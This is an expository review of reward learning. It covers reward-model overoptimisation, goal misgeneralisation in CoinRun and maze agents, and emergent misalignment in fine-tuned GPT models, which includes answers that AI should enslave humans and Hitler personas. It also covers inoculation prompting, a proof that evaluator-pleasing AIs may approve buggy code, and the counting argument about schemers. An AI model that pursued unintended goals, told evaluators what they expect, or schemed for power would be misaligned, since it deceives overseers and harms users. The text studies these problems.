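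Policies trained on imperfect rewards often, but not always, show the same rise and fall. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) optimised thousands of imperfect rewards in small simulated environments, and the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a clear case in a language model trained to answer medical questions using rubric scores, which grade an answer against written criteria. On medical questions from outside the training data, the model's score from a more trusted evaluator peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while its score from the imperfect evaluator kept rising to 72%.

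### Reward models with similar accuracy

The theory shows that two reward models can do equally well in testing and still lead to very different policies. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested whether this happens when developers train the same kind of reward model several times. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models by combining each of five random seeds for the general training on text with each of five for the later training on the task. The models differed only in these seeds, which set the network's starting values and the data it sampled.

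Accuracy on held-out data hardly varied between reward models, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point or less. But when two reward models with different seeds for the general training each chose the best of 16 new answers, they chose different ones more than half the time, both when the task was summarising and when it was acting as a helpful assistant. They disagreed even more about answers from a policy trained on one of them, especially when the penalty was weak.

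Razin and colleagues measured the gap between old and new answers directly. They trained reward models on different mixtures of existing answers and answers from the policy they were about to train:

| Training questions with the policy's own answers | Accuracy on existing answers | Accuracy on the policy's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 58.7% |
| Half | 75.8% | 64.0% |
| All | 63.0% | 66.0% |

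The reward model that performed best on existing answers performed worst on the answers it would have to score. Models trained with reward models of this kind tended to perform poorly.

An accurate reward model can also give poor results because its scores are too close together, which has nothing to do with new answers. Razin and colleagues made a reward model that ranked every pair correctly but gave very similar scores to all the likely answers. The policy learned more slowly from it than from less accurate reward models, because changing its answers barely raised its reward. A weak link between accuracy and results therefore doesn't always mean that the reward model fails outside its data.

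A reward model's accuracy is often only weakly related to how much a language model improves when trained with it. When Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 different reward models each, the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Accuracy is a better guide to the results of best-of-n sampling, which can choose only among answers that the original language model already gives. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found a rank correlation between accuracy and results of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a set of tests for reward models, also predict best-of-n results well, but for reinforcement learning it also matters whether the reward model and the policy come from the same family of models.

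Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found cases where the more accurate reward model led to the worse policy. They trained language models to judge which of two stories was better, using labels from a larger model that also rated the final policies. Some judges wrote their reasoning first, and others gave only a verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every model size, but the verdict-only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons.

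In one pair of runs, training a reasoning judge raised its accuracy from about 60% to over 80%. The policy that learned from the trained judge peaked at a rating of 803, then fell to 501. At the same point in training, a policy that learned from the untrained judge had a rating of 542.

The two kinds of judge learned by different methods, so the experiment can't show that reasoning caused the difference. The ratings also came from a model, not from human readers. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different model to compare stories from the two kinds of policy, it chose the story from the verdict-only policy in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to confirm the result. They also found that the weakest of five penalties for departing from the reference policy gave the highest ratings, so too strong a penalty can reduce quality.

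### Training a new policy on a learned reward

Developers often collect comparisons while the policy is still learning. If the policy starts exploiting a mistake in the reward model, people see the bad behaviour and their comparisons correct the scores. The final policy can therefore be good even if the reward model is wrong about behaviour the policy never tried or no longer shows. Developers can test whether the reward model has learned the task by freezing it and training a new policy from scratch.

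McKinney, Duan and colleagues, in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), ran this test on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. A program made the comparisons using a known true reward, so they could measure exactly how well each policy did. They varied how much the original policy practised between rounds of comparisons, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total, without changing the number of comparisons.

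With more training, the original policy ran better, but new policies trained on its reward model ran worse. New policies start out running badly, and McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward model had learned little about how to get from bad running to good, because the well-trained policy had produced mostly good runs for comparison.

The cause was easier to see in a small environment with two rooms, where the agent earned reward for staying in one of them. The original policies rarely left that room, so there was little data about the other. Some reward models gave high scores to places in the other room, and some new policies went there and earned almost nothing. Averaging the scores of five reward models prevented these failures. But both environments were simple, and more practice didn't make retraining noticeably worse in the small ones.

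Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, had more success with a different method. They used comparisons to learn corrections to a reward function written by a person, mainly where it was too generous. New policies trained on the corrected rewards were close to optimal in simulations of traffic control, blood glucose monitoring and pandemic policy.

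When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained the policies for longer, the pandemic policy improved further, but the glucose policy got substantially worse. The corrected glucose reward was good enough for the amount of training used while correcting it, but not for much more. They therefore recommend training a new policy for the same number of steps as the policies used to correct the reward.

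## Trained agents whose training behaviour fits more than one goal

A policy trained on a reward model can fail because the model gives wrong scores to behaviour outside its data. An agent can also learn the wrong goal even when every reward it received in training was correct. If pursuing either of two goals would have earned the same reward in every training situation, the agent's training behaviour fits both, and its developers can't tell from it which goal the agent will pursue in a new situation.

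Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent in a new situation competently pursues an unintended goal that earned the same reward in training as the intended one. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

### The coin at the end of the level

Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10, and nothing else is rewarded. A program generates a new layout for each level, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a route.

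Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same reward. In the test, they placed the coin at random. The agents still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin, which was the intended goal, and ran to the end of the level.

An agent that ignores the coin will still often run into it by accident, so its success rate can be misleading. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and dead ends. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports the same failure in a replication, although agents learned to pursue the coin when the training levels put it in more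 varied places.

"Go to the wall" was another rival goal that fitted the training rewards, because the coin was always beside a wall. To separate this goal from "go right", Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases, and every time it went through and kept going right.

The training method also produces a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from each state. The critic gave its highest values to states just before the wall, and the presence of a visible coin made no significant difference to those values. The policy and the critic learned from the same episodes but generalised differently, and neither learned to track the coin.

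The rival goal doesn't have to earn exactly the same reward. In another experiment, agents collected keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned reward. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, even though half the keys were useless.

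*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when few training levels distinguish the intended goal from another. Suppose the total reward in a level is always between 0 and 1, and the coin is away from the right-hand end in one training level out of 100. An agent that always runs to the end loses at most 0.01 on average compared with the best possible agent. If training can stop at any policy within 0.01 of the best, it can stop at this one. The proof doesn't establish how likely this is, but in the paper's experiments standard training did produce goal misgeneralisation when few levels distinguished the goals.

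### Honest answers and answers the evaluator would give

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to an AI that answers questions, including some that its developers can't check. They call an answer honest if the AI considers it the most probable one.

In one of their examples, an AI judges whether pieces of code are correct, and an engineer marks its answers. Suppose the engineer makes no mistakes during training, but would miss some subtle bugs that don't appear there. Here is how two capable AIs would answer, one that reports its own best guess and one that predicts the engineer's verdict:

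| Code | Engineer's verdict | Honest AI | AI that predicts the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: works | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Training: obvious bug | Faulty | Faulty | Faulty |
| New: subtle bug | Correct | Faulty | Correct |

The two AIs earn the same reward throughout training, so a training process that could produce any agent that behaves optimally in training could produce either one. The second AI would then approve code with subtle bugs, even if it could detect them. Friedl and colleagues prove that the same can happen with any two goals that lead to the same best policies in training but very different ones elsewhere.

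They conclude that no training strategy based only on feedback about an AI's behaviour can guarantee that the AI will be honest, even if all the feedback is correct. The problem is worse if the engineer makes mistakes in training that the AI can learn to predict, because an honest AI then gets less reward than one that predicts the engineer's feedback. Under some technical conditions, every fully capable agent will predict the feedback instead of being honest.

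The impossibility result assumes what Friedl and colleagues call indifference, which means that, for all the developers know, training might produce any agent that behaves optimally in the training situations. If the developers knew that their training method favoured honest agents over equally successful dishonest ones, the theorem wouldn't apply. The theorem also assumes that the AI and the developers describe the world with the same variables, and that the evaluator would make a mistake in at least one situation outside training. It doesn't rule out rewarding honesty directly, which might be possible if developers could read an AI's beliefs from its internal workings.

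The limits that Bellot and colleagues derived for the medical AI relied on knowing its goal, at least roughly. Here, even a perfect record of the AI's training behaviour fits more than one goal. To judge which goal is more likely, the developers need to know the inductive bias of their training method, which is its tendency to settle on some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well.

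### What maze agents learned to prefer

In a small test of inductive bias, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. "Find yellow things" and "find lines" both fitted its training. In 102 trials, excluding those where it had to cross the line to reach the gem, the agent went for the gem 89% of the time, so it had mostly learned to find yellow things.

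Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this on a much larger scale. Their agents saw pictures of eight-by-eight mazes, each containing an object. An agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other step. The training objects came in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (crosses, diamonds, pluses and rings), which gives 12 combinations.

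Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 objects. They then copied each agent and trained every copy on a second object, which could be any of the four shapes in red or black. This produced 96 agents with two stages of training, or 108 agents including the original 12. Each stage lasted 3 million steps.

For the tests, the researchers put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They added the colour green and two new shapes, so there were 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent had 100 attempts at each pair. Training had not required the agents to choose sensibly between two objects, so they might have wandered at random or chosen inconsistently.

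Brown and Young tested how consistent the choices were by giving each object a score for each agent and converting the scores into choice probabilities with the logit formula. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would reach more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right for 89.73% of held-out pairs, excluding those where the agent chose the two objects almost equally often. This average covers nearly 300 agents, including others they trained with an unrewarded second object in the maze.

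The scores therefore work as a utility function for the agents' choices in new situations, but Brown and Young fitted them to choices in the tests, not to behaviour in training. An agent trained in a maze containing just a red cross had shown only that it would go to a red cross rather than to nothing. Any scores for the other 23 objects fit that behaviour equally well, just as any utility for dumplings fitted the four lunches. An analyst couldn't have calculated the scores from the agent's success in training, and needed about 207 test pairs to predict the other 69.

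### Salient features and earlier training

Shape usually influenced the trained agents' choices more than colour did, and crosses had the strongest effect. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but the one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. In both cases, the training fit a goal of colour or shape equally well. Black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest effect.

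Langosco and colleagues' agent had favoured colour over shape. The two experiments used different objects and training set-ups, so neither shows that neural networks in general prefer one or the other. A developer who used the first result to predict the second would often have been wrong.

Earlier training also affected the agents' preferences. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, even though neither feature earned it any reward in the second stage. Across all the two-stage agents, features that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than they would have without the first stage.

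The effect was different when the two goals shared a feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross learned to value red even more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. The colour was already enough to lead it to the new goal, so it had less need to learn the new shape. Swapping the order of two goals that shared a feature could change the agent's preferences significantly, but Brown and Young didn't find strong order effects when the goals had nothing in common.

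All of these agents could succeed at their most recent task, so watching them do it would not show the developers which preferences remained from earlier training.

### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, treats the value of an object as the sum of the values of its colour and its shape. It simulates training by changing these values until the agent is likely enough to go to the training goal.

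The method also learns how training on one object affects the value of another. Let K(x, g) measure the similarity between objects x and g, as far as the agent's learning is concerned. If training on goal g continues until the values stop changing, and there is no other object in the maze, then

new value of x = old value of x + (T − old value of g) × K(x, g)/K(g, g),

where T is the value that the goal has at the end of training. An object similar to the goal gains value along with it. If the goal already has a high value because of earlier training, there is little left to learn and the other values change little.

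The similarity measure also applies to single colours and shapes. The more similar a feature is to itself on this measure, the faster the agent learns it. This self-similarity is 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds. The table shows the formula's results using Brown and Young's fitted similarities, with all values starting at zero and T = 1.

| Feature | Trained on red cross | Trained on red diamond | Trained on red diamond, then red cross |
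|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Cross | 0.67 | −0.14 | 0.25 |
| Diamond | −0.04 | 0.44 | 0.42 |

In the first and last columns, the values for red and cross add up to 1, so both agents value a red cross equally. But the first agent's preference comes mostly from the shape, and the last agent's from the colour. They would probably choose differently between a blue cross and a red ring. The last agent also gives a red diamond a value of 1.17, so by this simplified calculation it would slightly prefer its old goal to its new one.

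To test the full method, Brown and Young fitted it to three quarters of the training histories and used it to predict the preferences of agents with the other histories. They measured error as the KL divergence between the observed and predicted probabilities, so lower values mean better predictions.

| Method | Error on held-out training histories |
|---|---|
| Treat every outcome as equally likely | 0.368 |
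| Use only the last stage of training | 0.207 |
| Use both stages but ignore their order | 0.155 |
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 |

Fitting a separate set of scores directly to each agent's test choices gave an error of 0.092, which is about the best that any method based on such scores could achieve. Latent policy gradients therefore closed more than three quarters of the gap between uninformed guessing and this limit, using a single set of 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents. When fitted only to agents with one stage of training, the method also predicted the choices of agents with two stages reasonably well, with an error of 0.185 compared with 0.378 for uninformed guessing.

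Brown and Young also report that the method picked the preferred object 87.71% of the time, or 79.03% when they ignored attempts in which the agent reached neither object. These figures come from the same agents they had used to fit the method, so they are weaker evidence than the errors in the table. The order of training had clear effects in some cases but explained little of the overall variation, as the small gap between the last two rows shows.

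These results show that an analyst can predict which goal training will select, at least in a simple setting. But the 57 numbers came from the test choices of other agents, so the analyst still had to observe how agents of the same kind generalised before predicting what a new one would do. Brown and Young used one type of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, and trained each agent only once, so the same numbers may not work for other systems.

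### Emergent misalignment in language models

Developers often teach a language model a particular task by adding a final stage of training, called fine-tuning. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) found in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* that fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour far outside that task.

Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the answers contained security flaws and didn't mention them. The model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding tasks. It also gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. When the researchers fine-tuned the later GPT-4.1 in the same way, the rate was about 50%.

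Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. Its rate depends heavily on the questions asked. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that the original rate was only 6% on a larger set of 48 questions chosen in advance.

Emergent misalignment involves an ambiguity similar to the one in CoinRun, although the harmful answers, unlike the CoinRun agent's behaviour, don't seem to serve any particular goal. The fine-tuning data contain only coding tasks, so they fit both a model that writes insecure code but is otherwise helpful and a model that is malicious in general.

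In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues used the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for security flaws, for example for teaching purposes. The model didn't become broadly misaligned in the same way. They suggest that the effect of training depends on the intention the answers seem to reveal, not just on their content, and supplying flaws that a user asked for is no sign of malice.

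*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a general technique. The researchers add an instruction to the training data that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave that instruction out when they test the model. In a simple example, they trained GPT-4.1 on maths questions whose answers were always in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits. When the training data included an instruction to always speak Spanish, the model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals.

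Telling the model during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code. An instruction about code with subtle errors also worked, but a similar one that didn't mention errors did not. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad answers less surprising, so training does less to change the model's behaviour in general.

The instruction can also leave the behaviour in place under other conditions. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports experiments with training data that led models to identify as Hitler and to give misaligned answers 11% of the time. That rate fell to 6% with an added instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying, and to 2% when the instruction instead asked for the kind of answer a well-known person from the 20th century might give.

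But when the test included certain instructions, the second group's rate rose to 13%, higher than for models trained without any added instruction. These models never identified as Hitler when the test had no instruction, but they did so 90% of the time with the instruction from training. A developer who tested them only without instructions would have concluded that the problem was gone.

Later work has found the same pattern. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), every test instruction that resembled the training instruction increased misalignment, and even negating the training instruction often brought the behaviour back. In November 2026, *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* reported that an instruction tends to bring back more of the behaviour when the model's internal activity is closer to its activity under the training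 instruction. Similarity in internal activity predicted the effect better than similarity in wording.

### Why fine-tuning spreads

Part of the explanation seems to be that a model can become broadly malicious by making more use of something it learned before fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a pattern of internal activity that was present in the original model and common to four unrelated kinds of harmful training data. Removing this pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

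Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning could help predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. They also varied the learning schedule to look for a solution that fitted the narrow task at least as well but left the model better aligned, and found no strong examples. This suggests that the inductive bias towards the broad solution doesn't depend on one particular schedule, although their search might have missed better solutions.

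In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found that it was very sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Earlier work had reported that a little further training on good answers could quickly reverse it, but this rapid recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for answer length. They also found that some changes inside the model that others had linked to misalignment didn't consistently accompany misaligned behaviour.

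In November 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* compared eight models and 13 sets of fine-tuning data, and warned that two models with the same rate of misaligned answers can be misaligned in completely different ways. So developers who predict only that a model will give bad answers 20% of the time still don't know which bad answers to expect.

### Counting the goals that fit

Some researchers have tried to estimate the risk from advanced AI by considering how many goals would fit its training. In a 2023 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed AI systems he called schemers, which behave well in training because they want to gain power later. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since behaving well in training would help it achieve most of them. An AI that behaves well because it wants what its developers want needs a much more specific goal. Many more goals would therefore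 make an AI a schemer, and according to the counting argument, this makes training more likely to produce one, other things being equal.

Carlsmith himself relied on a looser version. He thought that because so many kinds of schemer would do well in training, people should take the possibility of schemers seriously unless they had good reason to think training would avoid them.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in 2024 that the same counting argument would wrongly predict that neural networks are useless outside their training examples. Vastly more functions fit a network's training data and fail on new data than fit it and succeed on new data, yet trained networks often do well there. Belrose and Pope concluded that the outcome depends on the inductive bias of training, not on how many solutions fit.

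The dumplings example shows why a count alone can't give a probability. The woman's utility for curry was 4, so she will choose dumplings if their utility k is above 4. But k has infinitely many possible values above 4 and infinitely many below it. If the analyst treats every value from 0 to 5 as equally likely, she has a 20% chance of choosing dumplings. If he uses the range from 0 to 100, the chance is 96%. The four lunches give him no reason to prefer either range.

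The experiments also support Belrose and Pope's view that training doesn't pick at random from the goals that fit. Langosco and colleagues got the same behaviour from agents trained with different random seeds. If training picked at random, some agents should have gone to the wall, some to the coin and others somewhere else. Brown and Young could predict the preferences of agents they hadn't used for fitting, which would be impossible if every set of preferences that fitted the training were equally likely.

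However, the inductive bias may not favour the goal the developers want. In CoinRun it favoured running right, and in the experiments with insecure code it favoured broad misalignment over a narrow change. The success of ordinary neural networks offers limited reassurance, because it is mostly on new examples from the same distribution as the training data. The CoinRun agents also did well on new levels from the training distribution, but they failed when the distribution changed because the coin had been moved.

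The experiments therefore support one part of Carlsmith's argument, that good behaviour in training doesn't establish a good goal. They provide little evidence about schemers, because none of the CoinRun or maze agents behaved well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, and emergent misalignment doesn't seem to involve such a plan either. So we can't use the share of these systems that learned something unintended to estimate how often training would produce a schemer.

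To make such an estimate, researchers would need to measure the inductive bias of the training used for advanced AI, as Brown and Young did for their maze agents. That would be harder, because Brown and Young could learn a maze agent's preferences by offering it new choices, but a schemer would have a reason to choose well in any test it recognised.

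## Choosing observations that separate rival utility functions

More data of the same kind may never separate two functions that fit the record equally well. If the analyst can decide what to observe next, he can look for a choice that will separate them, in four steps:

1. Keep several functions that fit the recorded choices.
2. Find a new choice on which they give different predictions.
3. Observe that choice.
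4. Discard the functions that predicted it wrongly, and repeat with the rest.

The woman's valuation of a fifty-fifty chance of $100 at $45 fits both power utility with an exponent of 0.868 and exponential utility with a coefficient of 0.004. The analyst then offers her a choice between $300 for certain and a fifty-fifty chance of $1,000. The gamble is worth about $450 to her under the power function and about $169 under the exponential one, so the power function predicts that she will gamble and the exponential function predicts that she will take the $300.

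Any sure sum between $169 and $450 would separate the two functions, but one near the middle is safer. Under the power function, she would lose only about $10 by taking a sure $440, so she might easily take it by mistake.

Suppose she takes the gamble, and the analyst discards the exponential function. The power function still has a rival that equals x^0.868 up to $1,000 and hardly rises after that, so it fits both of her answers. He could then offer her $2,000 for certain or a fifty-fifty chance of $10,000. Under the power function, the gamble is worth $4,500 to her, so she will take it. Under the rival, it is worth only about $450, so she will take the $2,000. If she gambles again, he can rule out this rival, but another that levels off at $10,000 will still fit. Each answer extends the range of stakes he has tested, but he still needs a structural assumption to predict her choices beyond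 it.

He should also be slow to discard a function if she makes mistakes. Suppose she takes the option she likes less one time in ten, and he initially thinks the power and exponential functions are equally likely. After she takes the first gamble, the power function is nine times as likely as the exponential one. If she also chooses the gamble in a second, similar question, it is 81 times as likely.

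### Picking the most informative question

When there are many rival utility functions, a good question splits them into groups of similar size. In the lemonade example, Alice knew only that Bob's ideal amount of sugar was at least 100 grams. If she also knows it is at most 200 grams, she can offer him 140 or 160 grams, and his choice shows which side of 150 his ideal is on. Seven such questions, each halving the remaining range, locate his ideal to within a gram if he makes no mistakes.

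Rival utility functions rarely divide so neatly, so researchers often use a greedy method, which picks the best next question without planning further ahead. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) describes one for choosing between rules that all give the right answers in training, some of them for the wrong reasons. At each step, the method selects the label that would eliminate the most remaining rules. The paper gives no worst-case guarantee for this method, but it estimates that the number of labels needed with randomly chosen examples is inversely proportional to the share of examples on which the rules disagree. If they disagree on one example in 100, random labelling needs about 100 times as many labels as it would if they disagreed on every example.

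*Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) uses a similar idea to choose among ready-made machine-learning models. Its method repeatedly selects the data points that should reveal most about which model is best, and a person labels them.

### Watching the same person in different environments

For behaviour that unfolds over time, the analyst can change the environment instead of the options. The taxi driver who goes to the station 62% of the time may not care about the queue there, or she may gain K units of utility from each time step in a short queue and lose K from each one in a long queue. As long as short and long queues are equally likely, her behaviour is the same for every K.

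Now suppose there are fewer trains, and the queue is short only a quarter of the time. With a discount factor of 0.9, the station is worth 1 − 0.45K to her. She still goes there 62% of the time if K is 0, but only 2% of the time if K is 10, so the analyst can work out K from how often she goes.

The two environments have to differ enough to give an accurate estimate of K. If the chance of a short queue falls only to 49%, the station is worth 1 − 0.018K. For a driver who doesn't care about the queue, an error of one percentage point in the measured share of trips would then shift the estimate of K by about 2.4. If the chance falls to 25%, the same error would shift it by only 0.1.

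Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove a general result for people who follow the logit formula and get a bonus for varying their actions. In a single environment, every reward function that fits the policy π has the form

R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v(s′) over the possible next states),

where v(s) is the long-run value of being in state s. Any v gives a reward that fits, which leaves one free number for each state, as in the bus engine model.

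A second environment gives him another equation of this form, with its own policy and unknown values. If the reward is the same in both environments, he can set the two right-hand sides equal. This gives one equation for each pair of state and action, and two unknowns for each state. With 100 states and four actions, he has 400 equations for 200 unknowns.

Some equations may follow from others, so having more equations than unknowns doesn't guarantee that the analyst can recover the reward. Cao and colleagues call two environments value-distinguishing if the equations determine the unknown values except for a constant added in every state. The analyst can then recover the reward except for a constant added to every step, which doesn't affect behaviour.

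The environments can differ in their dynamics, their discount factor or both. For example, the two reward functions for the driver's stop at the café led to the same behaviour with a discount factor of 0.9 but not with 0.95. The analyst might compare people who want the same things but differ in patience.

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* turns the condition into a test that a computer can run. For n states, the matrix of coefficients in the equations must have rank 2n − 1, which leaves only one number undetermined. In a grid of 100 squares where the agent sometimes slips to a neighbouring square, observations at two slip rates, 20% and 40%, were enough to pass the test. Observations at two discount factors with the same slip rate were also enough. Small errors in the estimated dynamics can change the result, so the paper adds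 a stricter version for analysts who have only estimates.

We can't identify the reward from any number of environments if part of the state, such as the weather, changes regardless of what the person does. The driver might enjoy rainy days more than dry ones, but she can't make it rain, so this preference never affects her choices.

The analyst can predict her choices without knowing how much she likes rain. The same paper gives a second rank test, which shows whether every reward that fits the observed environments leads to the best behaviour in a new one. In a windy version of the grid, watching experts under four wind patterns was enough to predict behaviour under any other, though not to identify the reward.

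The paper's other example is a model of a firm that invests under changing productivity. Data from two environments, where the random shocks to productivity had standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04, were enough to predict the firm's behaviour when the standard deviation was 0.6. This is far outside the observed range, so a prediction can be reliable even when the new environment differs greatly from past ones. When the analyst also assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, existing capital and new investment), the data identified the reward exactly.

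### Choosing which environments to use

Demonstrations are often expensive, so it helps to know which environments to try first. Amin and Singh showed in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that an analyst who can design any environment needs only a few. For a reward defined on d states, the number grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where ε is the error the analyst will accept. They also proposed a greedy rule for analysts who must choose from a limited set of environments.

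Most analysts have a limited choice of environments. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) adds that when feedback is also limited, a teacher has to choose both the environments and the questions to ask in them.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies an analyst who can ask an expert for a demonstration in any environment on a fixed list. The analyst first cycles through the list to estimate the reward roughly, then repeatedly picks the environment that should reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

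After the first phase, the upper bound on the loss from using the inferred reward in any listed environment shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. This rate doesn't depend on the length of the list. If good behaviour in an unlisted environment depends on parts of the reward that no listed environment reveals, there is an additional loss that more demonstrations can't reduce.

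In a test with 100 random mazes, the expert wanted to reach and wait at one of three goals, each with a different reward. Choosing the most informative maze from the start worked as well after 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did after 100. The method often chose mazes in which walls blocked all the goals. An expert who can't reach any goal in an open maze wanders at random, which shows that she values all the squares she can reach equally.

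The version that did best skipped the first phase, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. Choosing environments also made no difference when they all revealed the same information. The tests used small environments with simple rewards, and the analyst knew how noisy the expert's choices were.

### Finding the levels where an agent fails

Developers who train an agent on many game levels can do something similar without listing the rival goals, by finding levels where the agent does badly and training it more on those. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this as a way to prevent goal misgeneralisation.

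Abdel Sadek and colleagues measure failure by regret, the difference between the reward the best possible agent would get in a level and the reward the agent actually gets. If the coin is elsewhere in only one level out of 100, an agent that always runs to the right-hand end has low average regret, but its regret in that one level can be very high. Standard training maximises average reward, so it may leave this behaviour uncorrected. Minimax regret training instead tries to minimise the highest regret in any level. The researchers prove that if an agent comes within ε of the best possible result on this measure, its average regret is at most ε for any mix of levels from the same set. It therefore can't go badly wrong just because the distinguishing levels become more common.

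In practice, a program samples new levels from the ordinary training mix, estimates the agent's regret in each, and stores those with the highest regret. The agent trains only on stored levels, so a rare level that it fails can come up repeatedly. A more advanced method also makes small random edits to stored levels and keeps the edited levels where regret is high.

The researchers compared these methods with standard training in three mazes, where an agent controlled a mouse. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten, then tested the agents only on such levels.

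| Maze | Intended goal | Rival goal | Share of distinguishing levels that standard training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Go to the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests with keys | Collect as many keys as possible | About 10% |

In the maze where the cheese was usually in the corner, all the minimax regret methods produced agents that went for the cheese when only 1% of levels were distinguishing, meaning that the cheese was somewhere else. Some methods worked with even fewer distinguishing levels. The best combination, which used edited levels and an exact calculation of the highest possible reward, was robust in all three mazes even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

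That calculation is possible in a small maze but not in most real tasks. Without it, the program has to estimate the highest possible reward from the best result so far in that level. This failed in the maze with keys and chests. The distinguishing levels had few chests, so the agent seldom did well in them by luck, and the program underestimated how much better the agent could have done. It then stored the wrong levels, and the method with edits did worse than standard training.

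The methods also failed when there were no distinguishing levels to find, unless the edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner.

### Acting when several functions still fit

Sometimes the analyst has to act before he can rule out all the rival functions. This doesn't matter if they all lead to the same choice. Suppose a friend has to choose for the woman with the gambles, and can't tell whether the power or the exponential function is right. Under both functions, a fifty-fifty chance of $1,000 is better than $100 for certain but worse than $500 for certain.

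When the certain amount is $300, the functions rank the options differently, and the friend has to choose between cautious rules. One rule is to choose the option with the highest worst-case value. The gamble could be worth as little as $169 to her, so the $300 is the better choice under this rule. Another is to choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss compared with the alternative. Taking the $300 could leave her $150 worse off, because the gamble might be worth $450 to her. Gambling could leave her $131 worse off, because the gamble might be worth only $169, so the gamble is the better choice under this rule.

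Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, develop the second rule for reward functions. They choose the action or estimate whose largest possible loss, over all the rewards that fit the data, is as small as possible. They also report how large that loss could be, so the analyst can judge whether to collect more data. Most other methods pick an arbitrary reward that fits the data and treat it as correct.

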